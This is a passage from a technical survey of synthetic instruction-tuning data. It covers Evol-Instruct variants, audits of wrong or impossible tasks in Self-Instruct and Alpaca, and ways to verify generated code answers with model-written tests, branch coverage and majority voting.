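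Better answers may also have contributed to the 10.4-point jump in round 1. The older text-davinci-003 wrote Code Alpaca's answers, while GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to the rewritten tasks, so the new answers were probably better. The choice of teacher certainly affected the score. StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter code model, scored 59.8 when GPT-3.5 rewrote the tasks, 62.2 when GPT-4 did, and 55.5 when the weaker CodeLlama did.

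### Having a model improve the prompt

The changes in WizardCoder show a practical drawback of Evol-Instruct, which is that someone has to write new prompts for each field. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, had a language model do this instead. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, starts with a general prompt that tells the model to list ways of making the task harder, make a plan, rewrite the task with 10 to 20 extra words and review the result. It then improves the prompt in a loop:

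1. A rewriting model applies the current prompt to ten tasks.
2. GPT-4 reads the original and rewritten tasks, lists what went wrong and revises the prompt. It does this five times, which gives five candidate prompts.
3. The rewriting model applies each candidate to 50 other tasks and answers the results.
4. A program calculates a failure rate for each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest.

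The loop ends after ten steps, or earlier if the failure rate stops falling. If D is the set of 50 tasks and R is the set of responses to their rewritten versions, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{r \in R} F(r)}{|D|}$$

F(r) is 1 if the program counts the response r as a sign of failure and 0 otherwise, so each failure adds two percentage points. The program decides by looking for certain words:

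| Wording of the response | What Zeng and colleagues take it to mean |
|---|---|
| Starts with a phrase such as "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark | The rewrite is no harder, and often no longer a request |
| Starts with "Sure" and ends with a question mark | The rewrite leaves out details that the solver needs |
| Contains "please provide" | The rewrite has lost information from the original |

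These rules catch some infeasible tasks. In one example, the original task is to classify a dog, a cat and an ant. The rewrite requires seven categories and several criteria but leaves out the animals, and the model's response is a request for a list of objects.

But F depends only on the response's wording, so a prompt could have a failure rate of zero even if every answer were wrong. For example, if the task is to multiply 7 by 8 and the response is "The answer is 54", F is 0. The rules can also reject good answers, such as a well-written email to a customer that includes "please provide your order number".

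GPT-4's review in step 2 is more thorough because it looks at the tasks themselves. Zeng and colleagues used this kind of review on rewrites of 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and found several contradictions. In one rewrite, some owls hoot ten times a minute and others five, yet each owl hoots seven times a minute. The previous version was already faulty, since seven hoots per owl and a total of 15 hoots implies 2⅐ owls. In another rewrite, chicken costs both $3 and $2 per kilogram, as it did in the previous version. Later rewrites can easily carry a contradiction forward.

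GPT-4 uses what it finds to revise the prompt, so the review may prevent some later contradictions. The choice among the five candidates still depends only on the failure rate. If the rewriting model answers the owl problem with a number, the program counts the rewrite as a success.

Even so, the revised prompts produced more useful data. Mistral-7B scored 56.9% on GSM8K after training on the original problems, 63.2% after training on Evol-Instruct's versions and 70.7% with Auto Evol-Instruct. A 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model scored 57.9% on HumanEval after training on the original Code Alpaca, 61.6% with Evol-Instruct's version and 65.9% with Auto Evol-Instruct's. The results for conversation were mixed. On AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers to general requests, Mistral-7B scored 86.7% with ordinary Evol-Instruct and 84.4% with Auto Evol-Instruct.

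In a test on GSM8K, revising the prompt raised scores at first, but they fell quickly after 12 steps. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the prompt had accumulated unnecessary instructions.

### Drifting away from the original task

A rewritten task can also be harder just because it asks for something different. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Tree-Instruct* with 1,000 Alpaca tasks. GPT-4 rated how consistent the rewritten tasks were with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, and Evol-Instruct's deepening operation scored only 0.56. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because language models tend to add new text to the end of a task instead of developing what is already there.

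In their method, the model first represents the task as a tree showing how its main words relate. It then adds a set number of nouns or verbs to the tree and turns the result back into a sentence. This raised the consistency score to 0.69. When GPT-4 compared rewrites of similar length from the two methods, it judged the tree-based one closer to the original in 63% of cases.

One of the original tasks is "Implementing effective strategies to curb environmental pollutants in the atmosphere." After three rounds of deepening, the task mentions quantum science, socio-economic progress and the planet's ecological balance. The tree-based version stays on the subject and adds factories, vehicles and monitoring equipment. But it also keeps the original's poor wording, so the task is to "implement" these measures and enforce regulations, which a language model can't do.

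Zhao and colleagues also tested whether harder tasks help only because they add more training text. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on each data set and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Total tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Alpaca tasks | 186,464 | 46.0% |
| 4,000 Alpaca tasks | 757,042 | 55.9% |
| 1,000 tasks after Evol-Instruct deepening | 556,981 | 64.2% |
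| 1,000 tasks with 6 words added to the tree | 546,731 | 66.4% |
| 1,000 tasks with 10 words added to the tree | 608,556 | 72.7% |

The 4,000 ordinary tasks contained the most text but helped much less than any of the rewritten sets with a similar amount, so difficulty seems to matter independently of the amount of text. The 2.2-point gap between deepening and the six-word trees is much weaker evidence that drift does harm. GPT-4 rewrote the tasks, answered them and judged the trained models, so the whole experiment depends on one model's preferences.

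### Keeping only the best rewrites

Evol-Instruct makes one rewrite of each task per round and continues from whatever it gets. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-of-Evolution*, instead generate several alternatives and continue only from the best. They start with 5,000 random pieces of code from GitHub. GPT-4o writes up to three tasks from each one, then up to three rewrites of each task it keeps, for three rounds in all. Each task s gets a score:

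$$V(s) = V_{\text{comp}}(s) + V_{\text{div}}(s)$$

V_comp is an LLM judge's rating of the task's difficulty, from 1 to 10. V_div measures how different the task is from its closest match among the hardest tasks developed from other pieces of code. A task remains a candidate only if it is among the highest scorers and scores at least as high as the task it came from. GPT-4o uses the earlier scores to try to generate higher-scoring tasks.

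This gave about 75,000 tasks, and GPT-4o answered them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model trained on this data scored 80.5% on HumanEval+ and 69.8% on MBPP+. WizardCoder's version of Evol-Instruct, with the same starting material and teacher, gave scores of 77.4% and 64.8%.

The score doesn't account for whether a task is possible. A judge could reasonably give a high difficulty rating to a function that must return each invoice both once and twice, and this method would then favour it over a feasible version. Luo, Li and colleagues acknowledge that running the answers could improve them, but they leave this out of their study and rely on GPT-4o's general ability. The benchmark gains suggest that most of the tasks were usable, but they don't show how many impossible ones the search selected.

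### Combining rewriting with Self-Instruct

Self-Instruct is good at finding new subjects and Evol-Instruct at making a given task harder, so Majumdar and colleagues combined them in a method called Genetic-Instruct. In "mutation", a model rewrites one task using one of WizardCoder's five operations. In "crossover", it writes up to 20 new tasks based on three existing ones, much as in Self-Instruct. The program chooses between the two with equal probability and reuses successful results as starting material, so a task produced by one operation can later go through the other. Genetic-Instruct produced more than 7.5 million pairs from 512 interview-style programming questions.

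They compared the operations by training Llama 3.1 8B on 4 million pairs from each method. The average score over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions was 66.8 with crossover alone, 66.6 with mutation alone and 68.0 with both, a small improvement. The choice of teacher made a larger difference. With 1.5 million pairs, the average was 56.5 when Mixtral 8x7B generated the data and 64.8 when the larger Mixtral 8x22B did.

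Ahmad and colleagues used Genetic-Instruct for OpenCodeInstruct and separated the tasks by the last operation applied to each. A Qwen2.5-Coder model trained on 2 million rewritten tasks scored 87.2% on HumanEval, compared with 84.1% for one trained on 3 million Self-Instruct tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds of data gave 68.3%, so the advantage of rewriting seems to depend on the model.

*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) presents a later version of the method that adds written reasoning to each new task. To create a task by crossover, the model must combine elements of at least two of five example tasks.

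Genetic-Instruct checks its answers more closely than the original Evol-Instruct does. A parser first discards any program that isn't valid Python. An LLM judge then gives a yes or no after considering whether the code would run without errors, seems to solve the problem and is reasonably simple. Majumdar and colleagues call running the code "the ideal case" but decided against it, partly because programs may depend on missing libraries or on a larger project. The version of `common` that sorts the elements and then loses their order is valid Python, so it would get past the parser. In the main experiments, Mixtral 8x22B wrote the tasks, solved them and judged the solutions, so the same model that made the bug would have to catch it.

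## How wrong answers and impossible tasks get into the data

To check the quality of their Self-Instruct data, Wang and colleagues drew 200 instructions at random and took one instance of each. One of the researchers then judged the instruction, the input and the answer separately.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
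| Is the answer correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

The answers were the weakest part, but many of the bad ones came with a faulty task. Between 21% and 29% of the pairs had a faulty task, because 21% had an unsuitable input, 8% had an invalid instruction, and some may have had both. The answer was acceptable in 58% of pairs, and both the task and the answer were acceptable in 54%, so only 4% had a faulty task and an acceptable answer. That leaves 17% to 25% of all pairs with both a faulty task and a bad answer, which is roughly half of the 42% with bad answers. For those pairs, asking the model to try again might not have helped.

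One of the rejected instructions is "The house on fire! go!" GPT-3 answered with a plan to fetch a pan from the kitchen, fill it with water and put out the fire. In another task, people give numerical answers at an interview, and the question is which of them has the highest salary. The input has five numbers per person, such as "2, 3, 4, 5, 6", but no salaries, and the stored answer is just "Highest salary".

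The percentages are rough. With a sample of 200, the 54% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Only one annotator judged the sample, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, when the task was to find out "if you have any friends who like to play football or chess", GPT-3 wrote a Python function that searches a list of friends. The annotator rejected the instruction but accepted the answer. The teacher was the original GPT-3 from 2020, without instruction tuning, so the figures may not hold for data from later models.

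### Later audits

*Under the Surface* (2024) covers 800 pairs, 200 from each of four generated data sets. The error rate was close to 50% for Self-Instruct and for Unnatural Instructions, a similar data set from the same period. Errors were more common in closed questions, which have a specific answer, than in open ones such as requests for a story. Part of this difference may be because annotators can identify errors in a sum more easily than in a story.

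Audits of newer data often give lower error rates, though they measure different things. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated programming-contest tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini and had two strong reasoning models solve them. In a human audit of 150 tasks, 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct stored solution. The other 12.7% had wrong solutions, even though the researchers had run the programs to choose among them.

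*When2Call* (2025) describes generated data about when a model should use an external tool. After each version of their prompt, the researchers read a sample of the data, listed the errors and adjusted the prompt. In the final version, 94% of 150 answers were acceptable, but only 82% of 100 questions were.

Other audits are less encouraging. *Quality Matters* (2024) used automatic checks on ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two data sets for teaching models to use tools. In both, more than 33% of the examples had errors in the parameters, the values a model passes to the tool. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), an LLM judge found false claims in 11 of 40 training answers, or 16 counting less certain cases. With such a small sample, the true rate could be from 16% to 55%. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

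The audit in *DoG-Instruct* (2023) is also small, with 50 examples per data set, but the annotator looked up evidence with a search engine. Evol-Instruct's data and a version of Alpaca from GPT-4 had more factual errors than two data sets built from documents that people had written. This fits the idea that a teacher model makes more things up when it has no source to work from.

### Cleaning Alpaca

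Volunteers began cleaning Alpaca's data the month it was released. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a listing of open-source projects, Gene Ruebsamen created the AlpacaDataCleaned repository on 21 March 2023. The volunteers corrected some pairs by hand and others with rules that search for patterns in the text.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* describes the main problems in the original Alpaca data. Many instructions referred to data on the internet, which the teacher model could not see, so it made up an answer. The copy that Hugging Face hosts with the data also lists wrong answers, missing code examples and requests for images. One task asks for the area of a 4 cm by 5 cm rectangle, and the stored answer is blank.

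Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *Donkii*, took 300 Alpaca pairs that no longer appeared in the cleaned version and compared each with a similar pair from that version. Three of the researchers discussed every comparison and recorded an error only when all three agreed. They recorded 146:

- 77 cases of noise, such as the words "No input required" in a field that should be empty
- 29 tasks that needed an image, a table or a web page
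- 14 errors of fact or arithmetic
- 13 tasks with missing or unclear information
- 13 other bad answers, including blank ones

These numbers don't give an error rate for Alpaca as a whole, because the sample contains only pairs that the volunteers had changed or removed. They probably also overstate how common noise is compared with wrong answers, because a simple rule can find every "No input required", but finding a wrong average requires calculating the right one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that even expert annotators sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds during the discussion, a reason to be cautious about audits with a single annotator.

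Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) carried out a much larger audit in *CoachLM*. Seventeen language experts, with an average of 11 years of experience, read 6,000 Alpaca pairs and found deficiencies in 46.8%. This is close to the 46% in the Self-Instruct audit, but the experts could also mark a correct answer down for lacking detail or warmth, so the share of wrong answers was presumably lower. They did find infeasible instructions and irrelevant answers that pattern-matching rules can't reliably detect.

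The experts spent 129 working days on these 6,000 pairs, including rewriting the bad ones. At that rate, all 52,000 would take more than 1,100 working days, whereas generating the data set cost under $500.

### Five kinds of fault

The examples below are real. The one with contradictory requirements is from Self-Instruct, and the others are Alpaca pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues list.

| Fault | Task | Stored answer |
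|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Calculate the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 | 6.4 |
| Answer to a different task | Find the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008 | "The greatest common factor of 2, 4, and 8 is 2" |
| Missing input | Write a tweet summarising an article about an animal rescue in Thailand, where the input is just "The article" | A tweet about 63 rescued bears |
| Contradictory requirements | Given n words, return a set of l words of which at most l/n are among the n | A program that returns fewer than l words |
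| Something the solver can't reach | Summarise a New York Times article, given its web address | A summary of an article that the model couldn't open |

In the first example, the teacher model adds the numbers correctly to get 34, then divides by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. The task is fine, so a correct answer would fix the pair.

The second answer uses the wrong numbers, but its result, 2, is also the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008. A check that compares only the final number would pass this answer, and the model would train on an explanation based on a misreading of the question.

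The contradiction in the fourth example is harder to see. Suppose there are five words and the program has to return three. At most 3/5 of a word can come from the original five, so none can. The task is possible if the program may use other words, but the stored program picks from the original list, and no program can work under that reading. The stored program also fails the simpler requirement, because it stops one word short.

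The third task is impossible for everyone because the article is missing, while the fifth is impossible only for a model without web access. Many current assistants could open the page, but the stored answer would still be bad training data for them because the teacher wrote it without reading the article. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing information instead of making it up, and a pair like the one about the bears trains it to make things up.

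A model can partly answer some questions that it can't answer fully. One question in the *When2Call* data is about future tree growth in Yellowstone National Park. A precise forecast needs a tool, but a model without one can still answer that the trees will grow a moderate amount. This answer is vague but not exactly wrong, so people may disagree about whether the question-answer pair is faulty.

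### Writing the task before solving it

Many of these faults arise because the teacher model writes the task before anyone knows whether it has a solution. In *AutoGym*, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) make this criticism of systems that generate tasks for AI agents, an approach they trace back to Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct. They point out that whether such a task has an answer depends on the text the model happened to write.

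One Self-Instruct instruction is to find out the author's attitude towards working part-time. The task needs a text to read, but GPT-3 left the input empty. In its answer, it wrote a paragraph about part-time work and then concluded that the author was positive. Training on this pair rewards a model for inventing the text it should be reading.

Alpaca's teacher model writes the instruction, input and output in one reply, starting with the instruction. If the instruction asks for a tweet about an article, the teacher then has to write the article as the input. A convincing news article takes hundreds of words, so the teacher may write only "The article" instead, which makes the task impossible.

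Noronha and colleagues reverse the order with a system that first specifies a solution, then builds the data an agent needs to find it, and only then accepts the task. In two runs of 350 candidates each, 297 and 280 tasks remained after repairs, so 15% and 20% still dropped out.

### How rewriting adds faults

Evol-Instruct rewrites tasks to make them harder, but the teacher model that answers them stays the same. If the rewriting works as intended, wrong answers become more likely with every round.

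Rewriting can also make a task impossible, and this risk accumulates. Suppose each rewrite keeps a feasible task feasible with probability p, and an infeasible task never becomes feasible again. After k rewrites, the probability that the task is still feasible is

$$f_k = p^k$$

With p = 0.95, this is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 after four rounds, so 19% of the tasks in the last round would be infeasible. The value 0.95 is only an illustration. The share of feasible tasks would be 96% at p = 0.99 and 66% at p = 0.90, so small differences in the teacher's reliability matter a good deal.

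Evol-Instruct keeps the tasks from every round, so the final data set would have a larger share of feasible tasks than the last round alone. If all the original tasks are feasible and each round contributes equally, about 90% of the tasks across the originals and four rounds of rewrites would be feasible for p = 0.95.

The assumption that nothing ever gets repaired is too pessimistic. A rewrite can add the missing detail, and one operation in six replaces the task altogether. If an infeasible task becomes feasible with probability r, the share changes from round to round like this:

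$$f_{k+1} = p\,f_k + r\,(1 - f_k)$$

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.2, 86% of the tasks are still feasible after four rounds. With more rounds, the share would settle at r / (1 − p + r), or 80%. Repairs slow the decline but don't prevent it unless the teacher repairs tasks much more often than it breaks them.

### What happens when a filter removes apologies

*WizardLM* rejected answers under 80 words that contained "sorry" because these often meant the model was struggling with the task. This is a sensible way to find bad tasks, but it probably has a side effect.

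*Under the Surface* gives an example of an impossible instruction from the cleaned version of Alpaca. The task is to describe a figure in a photo, but there is no photo. In the stored answer, the model says it is sorry, explains that it can't view photos and asks for a description. This is about the best possible answer, but it is 43 words long, so Evol-Instruct's rule would remove it.

The only input to one Alpaca task is the phrase "Dataset of 500 people with the variable 'income'", with no figures. The stored answer is "The mean income is $50,000." This answer contains no apology, so it would pass a filter that looks for apologies.

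Suppose ChatGPT gets 100 impossible tasks, apologises briefly for 60 of them and makes up answers to the other 40. The rule removes the 60 apologies and keeps the 40 made-up answers. The data now contains fewer impossible tasks, but every one left has a made-up answer. The training data would therefore contain plenty of confident answers to impossible tasks and hardly any short refusals for a model to learn from.

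This is inferred from how the rule works rather than measured, and the numbers are invented. The harm the rule does depends on how often ChatGPT apologised and how many tasks were impossible. The rule would also remove some good answers, such as a short email apologising to a customer for a late delivery.

*Under the Surface* counts the photo task as an error because nobody can follow the instruction, while Weber-Genzel and colleagues want models to ask for any missing input. An audit of answers might well accept this pair even though an audit of tasks would reject it.

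### Programming questions that GPT-4o never solved

Researchers can roughly estimate how many programming tasks are faulty by having a strong model try to solve them. In *KodCode*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a data set of questions from 12 sources. GPT-4o made up to ten attempts at each question, writing a new solution and new unit tests each time. The table shows the share of questions for which more than two-thirds of the attempts succeeded and the share for which none did.

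| Source of the questions | More than two-thirds succeeded | None succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests for a Python function | 71.1% | 4.4% |
| Questions from open models, filtered for quality | 65.0% | 11.8% |
| Code for data structures | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Package Instruct, an earlier generated data set | 40.9% | 20.7% |
| Evol-Instruct data for code | 46.6% | 21.1% |
| LeetCode (interview-style problems) | 23.5% | 25.5% |
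| Code for algorithms | 39.3% | 27.9% |
| APPS (a collection of programming problems) | 30.9% | 38.3% |
| Documentation of Python libraries | 21.9% | 45.0% |
| TACO (contest problems) | 27.1% | 51.2% |
| Codeforces (contest problems) | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| Code Contests (contest problems) | 23.2% | 56.6% |

Xu and colleagues discarded the questions in the last column because they probably contained flaws. They discarded about a fifth of the questions from Evol-Instruct data, nearly five times the share for simple requests. The discarded questions were not necessarily all impossible.

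Some of the questions were probably feasible but too hard for GPT-4o. If each attempt at a feasible question succeeds independently with probability q, all ten fail with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. This is 11% for q = 0.2 and 60% for q = 0.05. The high failure rates for contest-style questions fit this explanation.

The tests can also be wrong, and a bad set reused across attempts would fail every solution. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write new tests for each attempt.

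Their control experiment gives a better idea of how often feasible questions fail. They applied the procedure to 381 questions from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with established tests, and GPT-4o's solutions passed its own tests for only 190 of them, about half.

The share of impossible questions could also be higher than the failure rate. If a question has two conflicting requirements, GPT-4o may ignore one in both the solution and the tests, and the attempt will succeed. The 21% failure rate for Evol-Instruct is best read as the share of questions that needed further checking.

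Wu, Li and colleagues ran a stronger solver, GPT-5, on their contest tasks and removed the 36.9% on which it scored zero. They suspect that most of these tasks were ambiguous or incomplete. That is more plausible for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, because fewer tasks are too hard for GPT-5. But the expected test results came from a vote among other models' solutions, and the audit of 150 tasks found that only 87.3% of those results were correct, so some of the removed tasks may have been fine.

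### How common unchecked code data was

When Xu and colleagues published their own data set for training code models in 2025, they also listed which existing ones had unit tests and verified solutions.

| Data set | Questions | Unit tests | Verified solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collected from people** | | | |
| APPS | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| CodeContests | 13,000 | Yes | Yes |
| TACO | 26,000 | Yes | Yes |
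| **Generated by models** | | | |
| Code Alpaca | 20,000 | No | No |
| SelfCodeAlign | 50,000 | No | Yes |
| OSS Instruct | 75,000 | No | No |
| AceCoder | 87,000 | Yes | No |
| Evol Instruct | 111,000 | No | No |
| Educational Instruct | 118,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Package Instruct | 171,000 | No | No |
| KodCode | 447,000 | Yes | Yes |

All three human collections had both. Of the seven generated data sets that came before KodCode, only Educational Instruct had both, and four had neither. Those four contain about 60% of the questions in the seven sets (377,000 of 632,000). This list of data sets isn't complete, and a data set without verified solutions may still have mostly correct ones.

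## Running generated programs against generated tests

Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct don't produce tests for their programming tasks. Paying people to write tests would bring back the cost that generated data is meant to avoid, so researchers usually have a language model write them. This makes it affordable to check hundreds of thousands of answers, but the tests can be wrong, just as the answers can.

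### How SelfCodeAlign checks an answer

Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, had a single model write the tasks, the answers and the tests, then trained that same model on the result. In their main experiment it was CodeQwen1.5-7B, a code model without instruction tuning. They started from about 250,000 Python functions taken from public code, all of which return a value, so that tests of the resulting tasks would have something to compare. The procedure has five steps:

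1. The model lists the programming concepts in a function, such as string matching or error handling.
2. It writes a new task using those concepts, with a randomly chosen difficulty and format (a function, a class or a whole program).
3. It writes several answers to the task, each followed by its own tests.
4. A sandbox with common Python libraries runs each answer against its tests.
5. The program drops every answer that fails and keeps one of the others at random. If none passes, the task drops out.

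The instructions for an earlier version of the method, copied on Ecosyste.ms, specify ten answers per task. BigCode's *starcoder2 15b instruct v0.1* was trained with that version, and its page links to the data from every step, including the answers before filtering.

In an experiment with 27,700 tasks, Wei and colleagues picked one answer per task at random, and only 24.1% of these answers passed their own tests. When they considered all the answers to each task, 15,600 tasks had at least one that passed. The failures include both wrong programs and correct programs with wrong tests.

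One weakness is that each answer is checked only against the tests generated with it. Suppose the model writes a correct program with five demanding tests, one of them faulty, and a wrong program with a single trivial test. Only the wrong program passes. Sampling more answers increases the chance that a wrong program comes with tests easy enough to pass.

Tests can also leave out part of the task. In one of the paper's examples, a class for handling email and web addresses includes a method that opens a page in a browser. The model's tests skip this method, with a comment that it can't be tested.

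### A wrong program that passes its tests

Another example in the paper is a task to count how often a substring appears in a text, counting only occurrences that don't overlap. This is the model's program, slightly condensed:

```python
def count_substring(text, sub):
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(text) - len(sub) + 1):
        if text[i:i + len(sub)] == sub:
            count += 1
    return count
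```

After finding a match, the program moves forward by only one character, so it also counts overlapping occurrences. In "aaaa" it finds "aa" three times, although only two fit without overlapping. The model wrote three tests:

| Text | Substring | Correct count | Program's result | Result the test expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abababa | aba | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| hello | ll | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mississippi | iss | 2 | 2 | 2 |

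The program passes all three tests. The tests with "hello" and "mississippi" can't reveal the mistake because the occurrences in them don't overlap. The test with "abababa" could, but its expected result is wrong. This error comes from the task, which gives 3 as the result for "abababa" right after stating the rule about overlaps, and the model reused that example as a test.

Either of these tests would catch the bug:

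```python
assert count_substring("abababa", "aba") == 2
assert count_substring("aaaa", "aa") == 2
```

The model's own tests would also reject a correct program. Python's built-in `text.count(sub)` counts non-overlapping occurrences, so it returns 2 for "abababa" and fails.

### Stricter rules in KodCode

In KodCode, GPT-4o writes a new solution and new tests in each of up to ten attempts. Xu and colleagues also required the tests to reach 100% branch coverage, which means that together they run every branch at each decision point in the program. If a program has an `if` statement, for example, at least one test has to make the condition true and at least one has to make it false.

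New tests must also cover at least as much of the program as those from previous attempts, which makes it harder for a wrong solution to pass because the tests got easier. This process produced 279,000 questions, each with a solution and tests. Reworded versions of these questions make up the rest of the data set, which has an average of 7.5 tests per question.

Branch coverage can show that tests never reach part of a program, but not that the program is right. In the substring example, the test with "hello" and "ll" alone gives full coverage, because the condition is false for "he", "el" and "lo" and true for "ll", and then the loop ends. The program is still wrong because it lacks a step that jumps past each match, and branch coverage doesn't detect missing code.

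### How much a fallible check improves the data

A test set is like a medical test that sometimes misses an illness and sometimes finds one in a healthy person. Its value depends on three numbers:

- p, the share of answers that are correct before the check
- a, the share of correct answers that pass
- b, the share of wrong answers that pass

Correct answers that pass make up a share pa of all the answers, and wrong ones that pass make up (1 − p)b. The share of the kept data that is correct is therefore

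$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose that p is 0.58, the share of acceptable answers in the Self-Instruct audit, and take a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 as an illustration. Of 1,000 answers, 580 are correct, and 522 of those pass. The other 420 are wrong, and 84 of those pass. The check keeps 606 answers, of which 86% are correct, and discards 58 correct answers.

Equivalently, the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b. Here a/b is 4.5, so the odds rise from 58:42, or about 1.4, to about 6.2. If wrong answers pass as often as correct ones, the check only makes the data set smaller.

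The table shows how the result changes with p and b when a stays at 0.9.

| Correct before the check | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 58% | 96% | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 82% | 53% | 31% |

The same tests give much worse data when the tasks are harder. With b = 0.2, nearly all the kept answers are correct if the model usually solves the tasks, but only about half are correct if it solves one in five. This is a problem for Evol-Instruct, which makes tasks harder on purpose. Hard tasks probably also have worse tests, since the model has to work out the expected results.

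A low value of *a* mainly reduces the amount of data. One of the SelfCodeAlign examples shows how a correct program can fail. The task is to write a class that stores words and their definitions. One of the model's tests adds the word "grape", and another expects to find it. But Python's test framework resets the data before each test, so "grape" is gone by then and every correct program fails. If faulty tests like this are more common on difficult tasks, the check will also make the data set easier.

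### When the answer and the tests share a mistake

When one model writes both the program and the tests, it can misread the task and build the same misreading into both. The wrong program then passes about as easily as a correct program passes correct tests. If the program and the tests went wrong independently, b would be tiny, because a wrong program has to produce exactly the expected result on every test.

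Let s be the share of wrong answers whose mistake is also in the tests, and suppose these pass at rate a. If the other wrong answers pass at a lower rate b₀, then

$$b = s\,a + (1-s)\,b_0$$

With a = 0.9, b₀ = 0.05 and s = 0.2, b is 0.22, of which 0.18 (sa) comes from the shared mistakes. For p = 0.58, 85% of the kept answers are correct. If the model wrote so many tests that b₀ fell to zero, this would rise only to 87%, because more tests based on the same misreading can't lower sa.

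Xu and colleagues found a real case while testing their procedure on MBPP, in a task that asks for the "minimum sum of factors" of a number. GPT-4o looked for the pair of factors with the smallest sum, which for 105 is 7 + 15 = 22. The benchmark's solution adds the number's prime factors, giving 3 + 5 + 7 = 15. GPT-4o's program passed GPT-4o's tests and failed the human-written ones. The task's wording is vague enough that GPT-4o's reading is understandable, but nothing in its tests showed that another reading was possible.

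### How accurate the accepted answers are

To measure the accuracy of KodCode's check, Xu and colleagues took the LiveCodeBench and MBPP solutions that had passed GPT-4o's tests and ran them against each benchmark's own tests.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accepted by GPT-4o's tests | Passed the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 90 | 80 (88.9%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 381 | 190 (49.9%) | 189 of 190 (99.5%) |

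The MBPP figure includes a manual correction. Some solutions with the right logic failed because MBPP's questions were unclear about details such as the input format, and the researchers counted these solutions as correct.

These results are very good, but they measure the accuracy of the kept answers, which also depends on how many answers were correct before the check. On MBPP, the check accepted two wrong solutions and rejected at most ten wrong ones, so it let through at least 17% of the wrong solutions. That figure is very rough because only two wrong solutions were accepted. The kept data was still 97.5% correct because GPT-4o solves most MBPP questions.

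The check seems to have worked better on LiveCodeBench. If most of the 191 rejected solutions were wrong, which is plausible for contest problems, the check let through only about 1% of the wrong ones. Contest problems usually have precise rules and worked examples, so GPT-4o is less likely to misread a task in both the solution and the tests.

People wrote the questions in both benchmarks, so accuracy on model-written tasks is probably lower. The X-Coder audit of generated tasks found lower accuracy, although it used a different checking procedure and harder problems.

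Ahmad and colleagues ran generated tests on a much larger scale. For OpenCodeInstruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote both the solutions and ten tests for each. In a random sample of 500,000 solutions, the average pass rate was 72.4%, but few solutions were near that average because most passed either all of their tests or none.

If each test were an independent trial with a 72.4% chance of success, only 0.724¹⁰, or about 4%, of solutions would pass all ten, and almost none would fail all ten. The actual scores cluster at these extremes, so the ten tests provide much less evidence than ten independent checks would. Even good tests would produce some clustering, since a correct program passes every one and a program that crashes fails every one. But Ahmad and colleagues attribute many of the perfect scores to the model's tendency to agree with itself, and many of the zeros to wrong tests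 or to programs that run out of time. A pass rate of 100% can mean that the program is right or that the model made the same mistake in both the program and the tests, and the distribution alone can't distinguish the two.

### Voting on the expected results

One way to reduce shared mistakes is to stop asking a model for the expected results. A model can often write a sensible test input even when it can't produce the correct result. For X-Coder, Wu and colleagues had a model generate only the inputs, ran several solutions on each input and took the most common output as the expected result.

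The solutions came from two models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B. Running all of them on the same inputs also avoids the problem in SelfCodeAlign, where each answer has its own tests.

The researchers then split the tests in half at random and give tests with larger input files up to four times the weight of those with small ones, because large inputs are more demanding. The solution with the highest weighted score on one half must also score highest on the other, or they discard the task. This guards against choosing a solution that happened to suit the tests used to select it, but not against a mistake that most of the solutions share, because the same vote set the expected results in both halves.

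Wu and colleagues tested the voting on 500 contest problems with known results, using only solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With four solutions, the vote gave the right result for 94.4% of inputs. This rose to 94.7% with eight solutions and 95.1% with sixteen.

The gain from extra solutions is much smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. If each solution were right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent ones would be right 94% of the time and a majority of fifteen 99.6%. The observed accuracy hardly changed, so most of the remaining errors were probably on inputs that many of the solutions got wrong.

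Mixing models helped more than adding solutions. In another experiment on 500 problems, four solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave an accuracy of 89.9%, while two from each model gave 92.6%. Doubling the mixed group to eight solutions raised accuracy only to 92.9%. Different models are less likely to misread a problem in the same way, though they sometimes do.

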